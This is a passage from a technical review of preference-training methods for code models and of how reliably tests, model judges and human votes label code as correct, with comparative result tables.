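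The model had already gone through extensive SFT and DPO, yet it showed little preference between the correct and faulty versions when it reached the decisive point. Focused-DPO therefore counts the differing code twice and leaves out the rejected program's suffix. Its margin is

$$\beta\,\big(2\,[\rho(m_w \mid p) - \rho(m_l \mid p)] + \rho(s \mid p, m_w)\big)$$

In the example above, the expression in the outer brackets is $2 \times 3.5 - 0.5 = 6.5$. Making the suffix after the error less likely no longer helps, but the prefix still cancels, so its probability can fall without penalty.

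Across five models of about 7 billion parameters, the average score on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+ was 71.4% before training, 72.2% after SFT, 72.4% after DPO and 74.7% after Focused-DPO. The score on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3.4% to 4.8%, which the paper highlights as a relative gain of 42.86%.

Much of the improvement may come from something other than leaving the rejected suffix out of the loss. When Zhang and colleagues put it back for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model solved two fewer problems on HumanEval+, five fewer on MBPP+ and the same number on HumanEval. Counting the differing code five times instead of twice lowered the HumanEval+ score much more, from 87.8% to 76.8%.

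### Rewriting one block at a time

Focused-DPO needs two programs that share a beginning and an end. StructureCoder, a method by Ren and colleagues, avoids this requirement. It removes one block from a correct reference solution and has the model fill the gap. If the completed program fails, the new block must be at fault, because everything around it comes from a working program.

The researchers parse each solution into an abstract syntax tree, which represents its nested structure, and choose whole functions, `if` blocks, and `for` and `while` loops as the blocks. The model writes each missing block five times, and the researchers use the solution's existing tests to separate passing attempts from failing ones. The DPO loss covers only the block, so the surrounding code is neither rewarded nor penalized. Training starts with short blocks and moves to longer ones. One problem can yield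 several pairs, which matters because the training set, APPS, has only 5,000 problems.

The table gives average scores for three Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+, APPS, LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench and its Hard subset.

| Model size | Start | DPO | KTO | Focused-DPO, rerun | StructureCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 38.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 43.2 |
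| 3 billion | 46.5 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 52.5 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 54.7 |

StructureCoder beat ordinary DPO by about 1.5 points at each model size. To check the argument about the suffix, the researchers included the suffix in the loss when training the smallest model. The LiveCodeBench score fell from 10.8% to 8.2%, but the average over all eight benchmarks fell by only 0.4 points, and the HumanEval score rose. Adding the prefix as well changed almost nothing, as expected from the algebra.

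The extra pairs may matter more than the narrower loss. When Ren and colleagues gave ordinary DPO the same number of training samples by repeating its smaller set of pairs, the average dropped to 36.9%, below the starting score. StructureCoder's samples were all different, so the model could train longer without memorising them.

Focused-DPO also gained less in this rerun than in the original paper. The 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval+ score rose from 84.1% to 84.8%, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported a rise from 84.1% to 87.8%. The rerun used a learning rate one-fifth as high, three epochs instead of ten, and different problems.

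### Pairs from debugging (Target-DPO)

A developer who fixes a bug leaves a record of where it was. Wu and colleagues use such records from a language model's own debugging. Their method, originally called IterPref, is named Target-DPO in the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*.

GPT-4o wrote tasks, each with a program and a test file. If a program failed, GPT-4o received the error message and revised the program, up to five times. The share of programs that passed rose from 36.7% at first to 67.5% after five revisions, though the last revision added only 1.2 percentage points. The researchers discarded tasks that GPT-4o solved immediately or never solved. For the others, they used the final version as the chosen program and a randomly picked earlier version as the rejected one.

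To find the changed lines, Target-DPO computes the longest common subsequence, the longest series of lines that appears in both programs in the same order. Any line of the rejected program outside this series belongs to the set $D^-$. The method keeps the chosen program's ordinary log-ratio but replaces the rejected program's with

$$\rho_{D^-}(y_l) = \sum_{t:\, y_{l,t} \in D^-} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

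The sum runs only over tokens in changed lines, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta[\rho(y_w) - \rho_{D^-}(y_l)])$.

Besides removing a penalty, this stops the shared prefix from cancelling, so training can lower the loss by making the prefix more likely. Target-DPO therefore rewards the whole chosen program, much as SFT does. In the example, the chosen program's log-ratio is −2 and the faulty line's is −3, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 1 and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.64.

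The debugging runs produced about 104,000 pairs. The researchers removed a pair if only comments had changed, more than 20 lines had changed, either program was longer than 2,048 tokens, or both programs had the same syntax tree. That left 84,000 pairs. They then had GPT-4o judge whether the two programs in each pair differed meaningfully in their logic, and kept the 59,302 pairs that did.

The same model still writes both the programs and the tests, and debugging against a wrong test can reverse a pair. In the `largest(nums)` example from earlier, the correct program `return max(nums)` fails the test that requires 0 for `[-4, -2]`. A model told to revise the program until it passes might add a bug to satisfy the test. The buggy version would then be chosen and the correct one rejected, with the loss concentrated on the correct line. Wu and colleagues checked 100 samples by hand and found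 no tests that contradicted their task, though many were simple and could miss edge cases. Zero errors in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rate could be higher among the training pairs, because a wrong test makes a correct first attempt fail, which sends it to debugging.

### Gains over ordinary DPO on the same pairs

The table gives average scores on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+ and both forms of BigCodeBench. It leaves out LiveCodeBench, whose scores changed between versions of the paper. All the training runs use the same debugging data, but the SFT runs use only the final, working programs from it. A dash means the paper gives no result.

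| Model | Start | SFT | DPO | RPO | Target-DPO | Target-DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct-v1.5 | 60.6 | – | 60.5 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 65.6 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 62.6 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base model) | 56.7 | 68.7 | – | 53.6 | 69.7 | 70.6 |

On these pairs, ordinary DPO did not improve one model and harmed another, while Target-DPO improved all three. RPO's loss includes the same SFT term that raised the Qwen base model from 56.7% to 68.7%, yet the model scored only 53.6% after RPO. Rewarding the chosen program was therefore not enough, and penalizing the whole rejected program seems to have done serious harm.

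Ordinary DPO did much worse here than in the experiments with Focused-DPO and StructureCoder, where it usually helped a little. The pairs may be part of the reason, since two versions from one debugging session are likely to be more alike than two separately written programs. The learning rate may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues used $10^{-5}$, twice the rate in *Focused-DPO* and ten times the rate in the StructureCoder experiments. If ordinary DPO needs a lower rate, the table overstates Target-DPO's advantage.

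Penalising one or two lines before and after each change, as well as the change itself, gave CodeQwen a score of 64.1%, below its starting point. Applying ordinary DPO to half of each batch gave 65.5%. Rewarding only the changed lines of the chosen program made the model lose much of its ability to write complete programs.

The method for finding changed lines also affected the results. If a repair changes the first and last lines of a function, the method in *Focused-DPO* treats everything between them as changed too. Using that method instead of the longest common subsequence lowered the Qwen base model's average over seven benchmarks from 64.4% to 61.9%.

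SFT on GPT-4o's faulty programs alone was enough to produce about two-thirds of the base model's improvement under Target-DPO. It raised the average score on HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench from 53.3% to 61.0%, probably because the programs taught the model how to follow instructions and format an answer. SFT on the repaired programs instead raised the score to 63.0%, and Target-DPO with the SFT term, which also penalises the faulty lines, raised it to 65.0%. SFT on a different set of 380,000 examples reached 65.2%, so the main benefit of the penalty may be that it requires less data.

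### Testing each function (STEP-KTODER)

Comparing two programs shows which lines changed, but some of those changes may be harmless. In August 2026, Nechnech and colleagues presented STEP-KTODER, which divides a program into functions and tests each one separately.

The method starts with reference solutions from APPS and TACO, two collections of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct rewrites each solution as several functions, and the researchers keep the 5,018 rewrites that still pass the original tests. The same model then writes test inputs for each function. The expected outputs come from running the reference function, not from the model's predictions, so they are correct as long as the reference function is.

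Next, the model in training receives the reference program with every function body removed and fills in the bodies, eight times per problem. To test a function the model wrote, the researchers insert it into the reference program and leave the other functions unchanged, so a bug elsewhere cannot affect the result. They also use the problem's original tests to label the model's complete program.

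The training loss combines both kinds of label:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{step}}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(\beta(r_i - z_0)) & \text{if function } i \text{ passes} \\ 1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_i)) & \text{if function } i \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the ordinary KTO loss for the whole program, $n$ is the number of functions, and $r_i$ is the log-ratio summed over the tokens of function $i$. $z_0$ is KTO's reference point, computed here over functions. The sum skips functions without a valid test, and only $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$ applies to programs with fewer than two tested functions. The researchers set $\lambda_{\mathrm{step}}$ to 1.

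This loss reduces the penalty on correct functions but does not remove it. Suppose a failing program has four functions and only the last is wrong. At the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$ pushes every token down with equal force. The function labels push the three correct functions up and the faulty one down with a quarter of that force, because of the factor $1/n$. The correct functions still receive 75% of the original downward push, and the faulty one receives 125%. Doubling $\lambda_{\mathrm{step}}$ would protect the correct functions more, but in the experiments it slightly lowered several scores, and dropping $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$ altogether was worse.

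The two labels sometimes disagree. In one task-scheduling problem, a program passed all the original tests even though one function left out a lower limit on the answer. The function's own tests caught the mistake. Ignoring such disagreements reduced the number of BigCodeBench Hard problems the 3-billion-parameter model solved from 19 to 17, which suggests that many of the disagreements reveal real bugs that the original tests miss.

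### How reliable the function labels are

Nechnech and colleagues checked the labels by repairing failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions. They replaced the functions labelled as incorrect with their reference versions and ran the original tests again. This fixed 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly picked functions fixed 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled as correct fixed 1.2%.

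The random result is fairly high because these programs have few functions, so a random pick often hits the faulty one. The 1.2% is the stronger evidence because it shows that functions labelled correct were almost never the sole cause of a failure. But the experiment left out failing programs in which every tested function passed, where missed bugs would be most common. In one such program, for a task about matching pairs of shoes, the only test for a faulty function used an empty list.

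A second check measured how many bugs the tests catch. The researchers made 27,958 altered copies of the reference functions, using edits such as flipping comparisons and changing arithmetic operators or constants. The tests rejected 92.6% of them. The rate for a model's own mistakes is probably lower, because artificial bugs tend to be easier to detect, as the hardware reviews in *RTLReviewBench* showed.

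Another experiment replaced execution with a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which read 88,469 functions together with their tests and predicted whether each would pass. It agreed with execution on 94.1% of the functions that failed, but on only 52.2% of those that passed. The overall agreement of 73.2% obscures this difference because it averages over about equal numbers of failing and passing functions.

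In the training data for the 3-billion-parameter model, passing functions outnumber failing ones by about 2.5 to 1. If the judge's error rates are the same there, 56% of the functions it labels wrong actually pass their tests. Training on its labels would then penalise more passing functions than failing ones. The effect was visible on BigCodeBench Hard, where the model solved 15 problems before training, 19 after training with execution labels, and 14 after training with the judge's labels. This result applies to one small judge predicting test outcomes, and judges that compare whole programs face a different task.

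### Small gains and a rerun of Target-DPO

STEP-KTODER's headline results are relative gains over ordinary KTO on difficult benchmarks. On the 148 problems of BigCodeBench Hard, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 19 instead of 17, which raised its score from 11.5% to 12.8%, a relative gain of 11.3%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's relative gain of 11.5% came from solving ten problems instead of nine.

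The two-problem difference seems repeatable. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard with STEP-KTODER and 11.3% with KTO. STEP-KTODER also did better on LiveCodeBench in every run, averaging 12.3% to KTO's 10.9%. On the other five benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points. Repeating the training rules out a lucky run, but every run was tested on the same problems, so the results cannot show that the gain would carry over to new ones.

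Nechnech and colleagues also trained their models with Target-DPO on its own dataset of about 59,000 pairs. The table gives averages over HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+, BigCodeBench, its Hard subset and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Start | DPO | Target-DPO, rerun | KTO | STEP-KTODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 40.8 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 51.1 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
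| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 50.1 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 54.9 |

In the rerun, Target-DPO changed the average by between −1.7 and +0.4 points and never beat ordinary DPO. In the original experiments, which used a slightly different set of benchmarks, it raised the average by 2.4 points for DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct-v1.5 and 4.0 for CodeQwen. Both models had also gone through instruction training.

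However, the training setups were very different. Wu and colleagues updated all of a model's weights, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for 7-billion-parameter models and 128 pairs per update. The rerun used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, with 16 pairs per update. Its learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, 20 times lower, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training. The rerun also went through the data once, whereas the original runs did so at least twice. The rerun used the same settings for ordinary DPO, which makes the comparison consistent, but they may have kept Target-DPO from learning much from its data.

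The data could also explain part of the gap. Target-DPO's pairs contain programs written by GPT-4o, while STEP-KTODER uses programs written by the model being trained and, for the Qwen models, reference solutions too. A model that changes only slightly is unlikely to learn GPT-4o's way of writing code, and learning it accounted for much of the original gain on the base model. Because each method used its own data, the rerun does not show whether labelling functions works better than penalising changed lines.

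## Preferences judged without tests (CodeFavor and CodeUltraFeedback)

Tests don't measure whether code is easy to read or follows a team's conventions, and they can miss security flaws. For example, a program that looks up customers by pasting the user's input into a database command passes ordinary tests because it finds the right customer for ordinary names, but an attacker can type text that deletes the table. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) studies five properties besides correctness: security, efficiency, complexity, conciseness and freedom from "code smells", which are signs of deeper problems.

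Other programs are hard to run at all. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, point out that a piece of code may be incomplete, or may need particular hardware and exact versions of other software that are difficult to work out from the code. Their method, CodeFavor, makes preference pairs without running anything. (This is a different group from the makers of DSTC.)

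### Pairs from commits and critiques

CodeFavor takes some of its pairs from commits, the recorded changes in software projects. The researchers gave 22,469 Python commits to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model explained each change and discarded those that were trivial or unclear. For the rest, it wrote a task description that fits the code before and after the change, named the criterion on which the new version is better, and rewrote both versions to bring out the difference. The rewritten new version became the chosen program. This produced 20,641 pairs, from about 92% of the commits.

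The other pairs come from critiques. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote programs for 50,661 tasks, and the 70-billion-parameter model reviewed them. When the larger model found a serious problem, it named the criterion and wrote a revised program, which became the chosen program in the pair. It revised 82% of the drafts, giving 41,595 pairs.

In both cases, the label is correct only if the later version is better. A commit can introduce a bug, and so can a model that rewrites the commit. A critic can also try to fix a program that was already correct. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to choose between a correct program and a faulty one, it scored 55.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

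The researchers used the pairs to train preference models, not code generators. A preference model receives a task, two programs and a criterion, and picks the program that better meets the criterion. A developer could use the model to label pairs for DPO, but the experiments measure only how well it labels them.

To measure this, the researchers built CodePrefBench, a benchmark that includes 660 pairs of correct and faulty programs, 352 pairs of fast and slow ones, and 207 pairs of secure and vulnerable ones. The correctness labels come from tests, the speed labels from counts of processor instructions, and the security labels from static analysers, which search code for risky patterns without running it.

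CodeFavor trained four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Before training, the models averaged 50% on the correctness pairs, no better than guessing. Versions trained to answer with a single letter reached 54% after training on commits and 59% after training on critiques. On the speed pairs, the average was 71% before training, 73% after training on commits and 70% after training on critiques.

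A further experiment suggests that the models did not merely learn to recognise the larger model's writing, although it wrote every chosen program in the critique pairs. Accuracy changed little when the same model wrote both programs in a pair. With Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, accuracy on correctness was 59.8% when the larger model revised the smaller one's drafts, 58.9% when the smaller model revised its own, and 60.7% when the larger model revised its own.

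Comments made code harder for the models to judge, since a confident explanation can make faulty code look right. The researchers had removed comments from the critique pairs and from the benchmark's correctness, speed and security pairs. When they restored the benchmark's comments, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for another.

### How well developers label pairs

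Liu and colleagues also had 18 software developers label the benchmark, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. Each judgment took 7.8 minutes on average, so each pair took 23.4 minutes of developer time. Judging correctness took 6.8 minutes per developer, while judging speed or security took about 9.

At California's minimum wage, a pair cost about $6.10 in labor. At that rate, CodeDPO's 114,000 pairs would have cost nearly $700,000 to make, instead of about $80.

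The table gives scores in percent, with a tie counted as half a correct answer.

| Who judged | Correctness | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 84.9 | 74.9 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 68.9 | 78.3 | 99.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8 | 81.2 | 99.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8 | 79.9 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 51.4 | 69.7 | 82.9 |
| Mistral Nemo, trained with CodeFavor | 58.8 | 77.8 | 96.6 |

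The developers were much better than the models at judging correctness, but worse than the best models at judging speed and far worse at judging security. Their security score was low mainly because they called 73.9% of the pairs a tie, which earns half credit, so ties contribute 37 of the 59.7 points. They picked the secure program in about 23% of pairs and the vulnerable one in about 3%. When they did choose, they were right 87% of the time, compared with 93% for correctness and 78% for speed. A dataset of these developers' choices would therefore contain few security pairs, but most would be in the right order.

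The models could also have reached their near-perfect security scores by recognising known risky patterns, without being able to find an unfamiliar flaw. The static analysers flag these patterns, and GPT-4o wrote the secure versions by removing them.

The benchmark may understate how well models can judge correctness. All its correct programs are human-written reference solutions and all its faulty ones come from language models, so a model judge that favours the style of model-written code would lose points even if it could follow the logic. All these judges date from 2024, so the gap between developers and models may have closed since.

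### Ratings from a model judge (CodeUltraFeedback)

In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) used a model judge to label pairs for training a code generator directly. They assigned each of 10,000 tasks from a public collection to one of five coding preferences: following instructions, explaining the code, complexity and efficiency, readability, and style. For each task, they picked four models at random from a pool of 14 and gave each a randomly chosen principle to follow, so that the answers would vary.

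GPT-3.5-Turbo then read all four answers together, rated each from 1 to 5 on the assigned preference, and gave a reason. The prompt's criteria for readability, for example, were clear code and comments that are short, relevant and easy to understand. The highest-rated answer became the chosen response and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. This produced 9,500 pairs for DPO, with 500 tasks set aside for evaluation.

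Weyssow and colleagues trained three versions of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, one with DPO on these pairs, one with SFT on about 100,000 answers written by GPT-4, and one with SFT followed by DPO. They measured correctness on HumanEval+ and had two model judges rate the answers to the 500 evaluation tasks from 1 to 10, with GPT-4-Turbo's answers as references.

| Training | HumanEval+, pass@1 | HumanEval+, solved in ten tries | Rating by GPT-3.5 | Rating by GPT-4 |
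|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 54.9 | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| SFT | 45.6 | 79.3 | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO | 35.8 | 70.1 | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| SFT, then DPO | 36.7 | 69.5 | 7.08 | 5.85 |

SFT raised pass@1 from 33.2% to 45.6%, and DPO then lowered it by 8.9 points, or about 15 of the 164 problems, to 36.7%. The final score was still 10.5% higher than the starting score in relative terms, a gain of about six problems, even though correctness was not one of the five preferences. Weyssow and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to SFT.

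DPO alone raised pass@1 by 2.6 points, or about four problems. The ratings may have favoured capable models, since GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged 3.98 and those of the weakest model, WizardLM-7B, 2.62. If the higher-rated answers were also more often correct, DPO could have improved correctness as a side effect. The share of problems solved at least once in ten tries rose much more, from 54.9% to 70.1%, so the model's answers may mainly have become more varied.

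It is less clear why DPO did so much harm after SFT, but the judge is one likely cause. When Weyssow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate HumanEval+ solutions for correctness and usefulness, it gave similar ratings to those that passed the tests and those that failed. Its style labels are unlikely to have separated working programs from broken ones any better, so many pairs probably preferred a wrong program to a correct one.

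The source of the answers may matter too. SFT had taught the model to write like GPT-4, but for 73% of tasks the best-rated answer came from a model other than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so DPO may have pulled the model away from better code. Training also ran for five epochs, long enough for the model to fit its training pairs completely.

It is also unclear whether DPO brought the model's responses closer to the intended preferences. DPO after SFT raised the average rating from 5.83 to 7.08 when the judge was GPT-3.5, which had also labelled the pairs, but only from 5.84 to 5.85 when the judge was GPT-4. The model had learned to write responses that GPT-3.5 rates highly, which is useful only if people prefer them too.

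To check this, two of the researchers rated 100 of the trained model's answers by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. On readability, GPT-3.5's kappa with the two people was 0.83 and 0.91, higher than the 0.64 between the two people. On following instructions, it was only 0.29 and 0.32. But the researchers counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within two points of each other, so a 7 agreed with a 9. DPO raised GPT-3.5's ratings of the model's answers by less than two points.

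### How far experts agree about style

A judge can only learn people's taste in code if people share one. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in a pair solve the same task but differ in one of four ways: how many comments they have, how far they divide the work into functions, how their time and memory use grows with the input, or how they score on a readability formula.

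The researchers hired 73 experts with computer science degrees, and three of them rated each pair on a scale from 0, a strong preference for one program, to 5, a strong preference for the other, with no neutral option. The table shows the average difference between two experts' ratings of the same pair.

| Difference between the programs | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|
| Readability | 1.49 |
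| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Division into functions | 1.81 |
| Comments | 1.93 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

Two people who rated at random would differ by 1.94 points on average. On comments, then, one expert's rating was almost no help in predicting another's. The comparison is rough because it assumes that experts use all six ratings equally often. Still, a dataset that records one person's view of each pair would mostly capture individual taste. In a separate survey, 25 software engineers confirmed that company and project requirements influence all four properties, so the better program may depend on where it will be used.

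Mokhova and colleagues had five models rate the same pairs and measured how far each rating fell from the three experts' average rating. The distance was 1.25 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, 1.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.85 for GPT-5 mini. An average of three ratings tends to lie near the middle of the scale, which makes it easier to match closely than a single expert's rating, so these figures do not show that Qwen agrees with the experts better than they agree with one another. GPT-5 mini used each of the six ratings about as often as the experts did, but often gave them to different pairs.

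The models also often changed their choices when the options were reordered. The researchers asked 13 models to choose between two options, then swapped the order and asked again. Gemini 3 Flash, with two worked examples in its prompt, was the most consistent, but it made the same choice only 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Without examples, three of the smaller models almost always picked the option in the same position. A developer can catch such answers by asking in both orders and dropping the pairs on which the model's choice changes.

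In another test, each model first stated whether it preferred, for example, minimal or extensive comments, and then chose between the two programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the program that matched its stated preference only 27% of the time. Describing a house style to a model judge may therefore not be enough to make it apply that style.

### Votes by users

Companies and universities also collect preferences from people at work, without paying them for it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 11,604 votes from 1,642 users in three months. By then, its extension had served over 4.5 million suggestions, about 390 per vote.

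Users took a median of seven seconds to vote, which is long enough to notice a completion that misses the point but not to trace its logic. CodeFavor's developers needed almost seven minutes to judge correctness. The votes also ranked the ten models very differently from three benchmarks based on tests, with Spearman correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. The correlation was 0.62 with the ranking from coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

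A low correlation between rankings does not show that users accept faulty code. Most of the completions filled gaps in existing files, which the benchmarks barely measure, and a correlation across ten or fewer models is imprecise. *SWE-IF* (2025) offers more direct evidence that correctness is part of what people want. Across 31 models, a combined score for correctness and instruction following predicted human preferences much better than either score alone.

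*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets users run the programs before voting. Its website runs both models' code and shows the results side by side, and users can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code. In five months it recorded about 14,000 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept the 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had made at least two requests and the code had run.

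These votes look fairly reliable. Two experienced programmers each rejudged 470 of the comparisons, running all the code and taking up to ten minutes per comparison. They agreed with the users' votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). The model ranking based on the users' votes also correlated with BigCodeBench at 0.43, higher than Copilot Arena's ranking did with any test-based benchmark.

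The two projects differ in too many ways to conclude that running the code made the votes more accurate. For example, more than a third of BigCodeArena's tasks involve web design, where users can see many faults immediately. Testing this directly would require the same people to judge the same programs with and without running them. Even when a program was running, users spent 30 seconds or less using it in 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, which left little time to find a bug in an unusual case.

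Both collections are small for training. BigCodeArena has 4,731 votes, including ties. Copilot Arena has published only 114 examples, by Zhuo and colleagues' count, because its completions contain users' private code.

### Whether running the code helps a model judge

Zhuo and colleagues did make the comparison for model judges. They asked 15 models to predict the users' votes, first from the code alone and then from the code and the program's output, such as error messages or a screenshot. The judges could pick either program or declare a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of the time they matched the users.

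| Judge | Code only | With output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved when they were shown the code's output. The gains were largest for diagrams, since they are hard to picture from code. Qwen rose from 56.4% to 76.5% on them. Both InternVL models got worse, so the output can also confuse a judge.

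Even the best judge fell well short of the 80–86% agreement that the human experts reached, but it saw only a screenshot of the program's opening state, while people could try the buttons. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both conditions. The benefit of showing judges the output is consistent with the function-level experiment by Nechnech and colleagues, in which a judge that only read the code rejected almost half of the working functions.

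### Contracts that are hard to run (RAPO-Sol)

RAPO-Sol, the October 2026 method that pairs real smart contracts with altered copies, needs neither tests nor a judge. This is useful because many contracts depend on other contracts, libraries and compiler versions that are missing from the dataset. Wang and colleagues had no practical way to run all 5,470 of their contracts, which average 19 functions each.

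The method searches a real contract for code that often matters for security and changes about a tenth of the places it finds, or at least one. The changes fall into four groups:

- Conditions: changing `amount <= balance` to `amount < balance`.
- Visibility: letting outsiders call a function that was meant for internal use.
- Data: replacing the amount of money sent with zero, or changing where the contract stores an argument.
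- Payments: replacing a transfer that stops the contract on failure with one that only reports the failure.

A filter then discards copies that are unchanged or obviously malformed, such as those with unbalanced brackets. It does not compile the code or check that the edit causes harm. For example, changing where an argument is stored may only make the contract more expensive to run, which would leave the pair tied on correctness. The chosen contract may also be faulty, because most of the originals come from Etherscan, a site that verifies that published source code matches the deployed program but does not check the program for bugs.

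RAPO-Sol first fine-tunes the model with a similar contract added to each training prompt, then applies DPO. To separate the two steps, Wang and colleagues also ran DPO after ordinary SFT. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DPO then raised the average similarity to real contracts from 0.653 to 0.689, about as much as it added in the full method.

Making many more edits hurt training. In a contract with 40 suitable places, the standard setting changes four. Changing 70% of them, or 28, lowered Qwen's similarity score after DPO from 0.707 to 0.652, below the 0.672 it had before DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that heavily damaged contracts no longer resemble anything a model would write. The label on such a pair is almost certainly right, since a contract with 28 of these edits is very unlikely to work, but the pair is worse for training than one with four edits and a less certain label.

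## How often tests mislabel real software fixes (SWE-Gym-Verified)

When code can run, most developers still label it with tests, and researchers have measured how often those labels are wrong. Early measurements covered short exercises and programming contests. Audits of real software fixes came later, and the most detailed one is from November 2026.

### Exercises and contests

HumanEval was the first well-known case. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* added tests to it, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs the original tests had accepted was wrong. One task asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, but it still passed the original tests. Of the 164 reference solutions, 18 also had defects. The one for checking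 dates rejected December 31, 1999, because it lacked a pair of brackets.

Tests for contest problems also accept wrong programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced the CodeContests dataset and compared it with older ones. The researchers took 50 problems from each dataset for which their model had found a passing program, and checked one such program per problem by hand. The program was wrong for 60% of the problems in APPS, 30% in HumanEval and 62% in a raw version of CodeContests. Adding tests and dropping problems with too few of them cut the CodeContests figure to 4% on the validation problems. The training problems have fewer than half as many tests on average, and the researchers did not filter them, so their labels are probably worse.

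The added tests also caused the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. Their inputs came from random changes to existing ones, and many broke the rules of the problem, such as a graph with a cycle where the problem allows none. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeContests+* that only 67.1% of the dataset's generated tests had valid inputs. They then ran 1.72 million submissions from contestants on 10,166 of the problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. One cause was invalid inputs, and another was that some problems have many right answers but the tests accepted only one.

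To fix this, Wang and colleagues had a language model write three programs for each problem: one to generate inputs, one to check them against the rules and one to judge the outputs. The new test sets had about a quarter as many tests, yet over 80% more problems had tests that judged both correct and wrong submissions with 90% accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on the better tests gained 0.7 to 2.6 points at each difficulty level of LiveCodeBench. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had a model describe flawed solutions and then write inputs that would make them fail. The share of passing programs that were correct rose by 11 points on average. Better tests helped in both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning.

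Even the improved test collections make errors. The tests in *CodeContests-O* (2026) reject 90.9% of wrong programs, up from 81.5% for the original dataset, and accept 89.4% of correct ones. Both error rates are close to the 10% assumed in the first section's worked example. The tests in *AetherCode* (2025), which experts helped to write, classify every program in the benchmark's collection correctly, but they may miss mistakes that don't appear in those programs.

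### Why real software is harder to test

A contest problem specifies the correct outputs exactly, but a real software task usually starts from an issue, a short report of a bug or missing feature. The developers later submit their fix in a pull request with new tests. Whoever writes those tests already knows the fix, so the tests may require details that aren't in the issue. The benchmark SWE-bench uses such tests to grade patches, the code changes that a model proposes.

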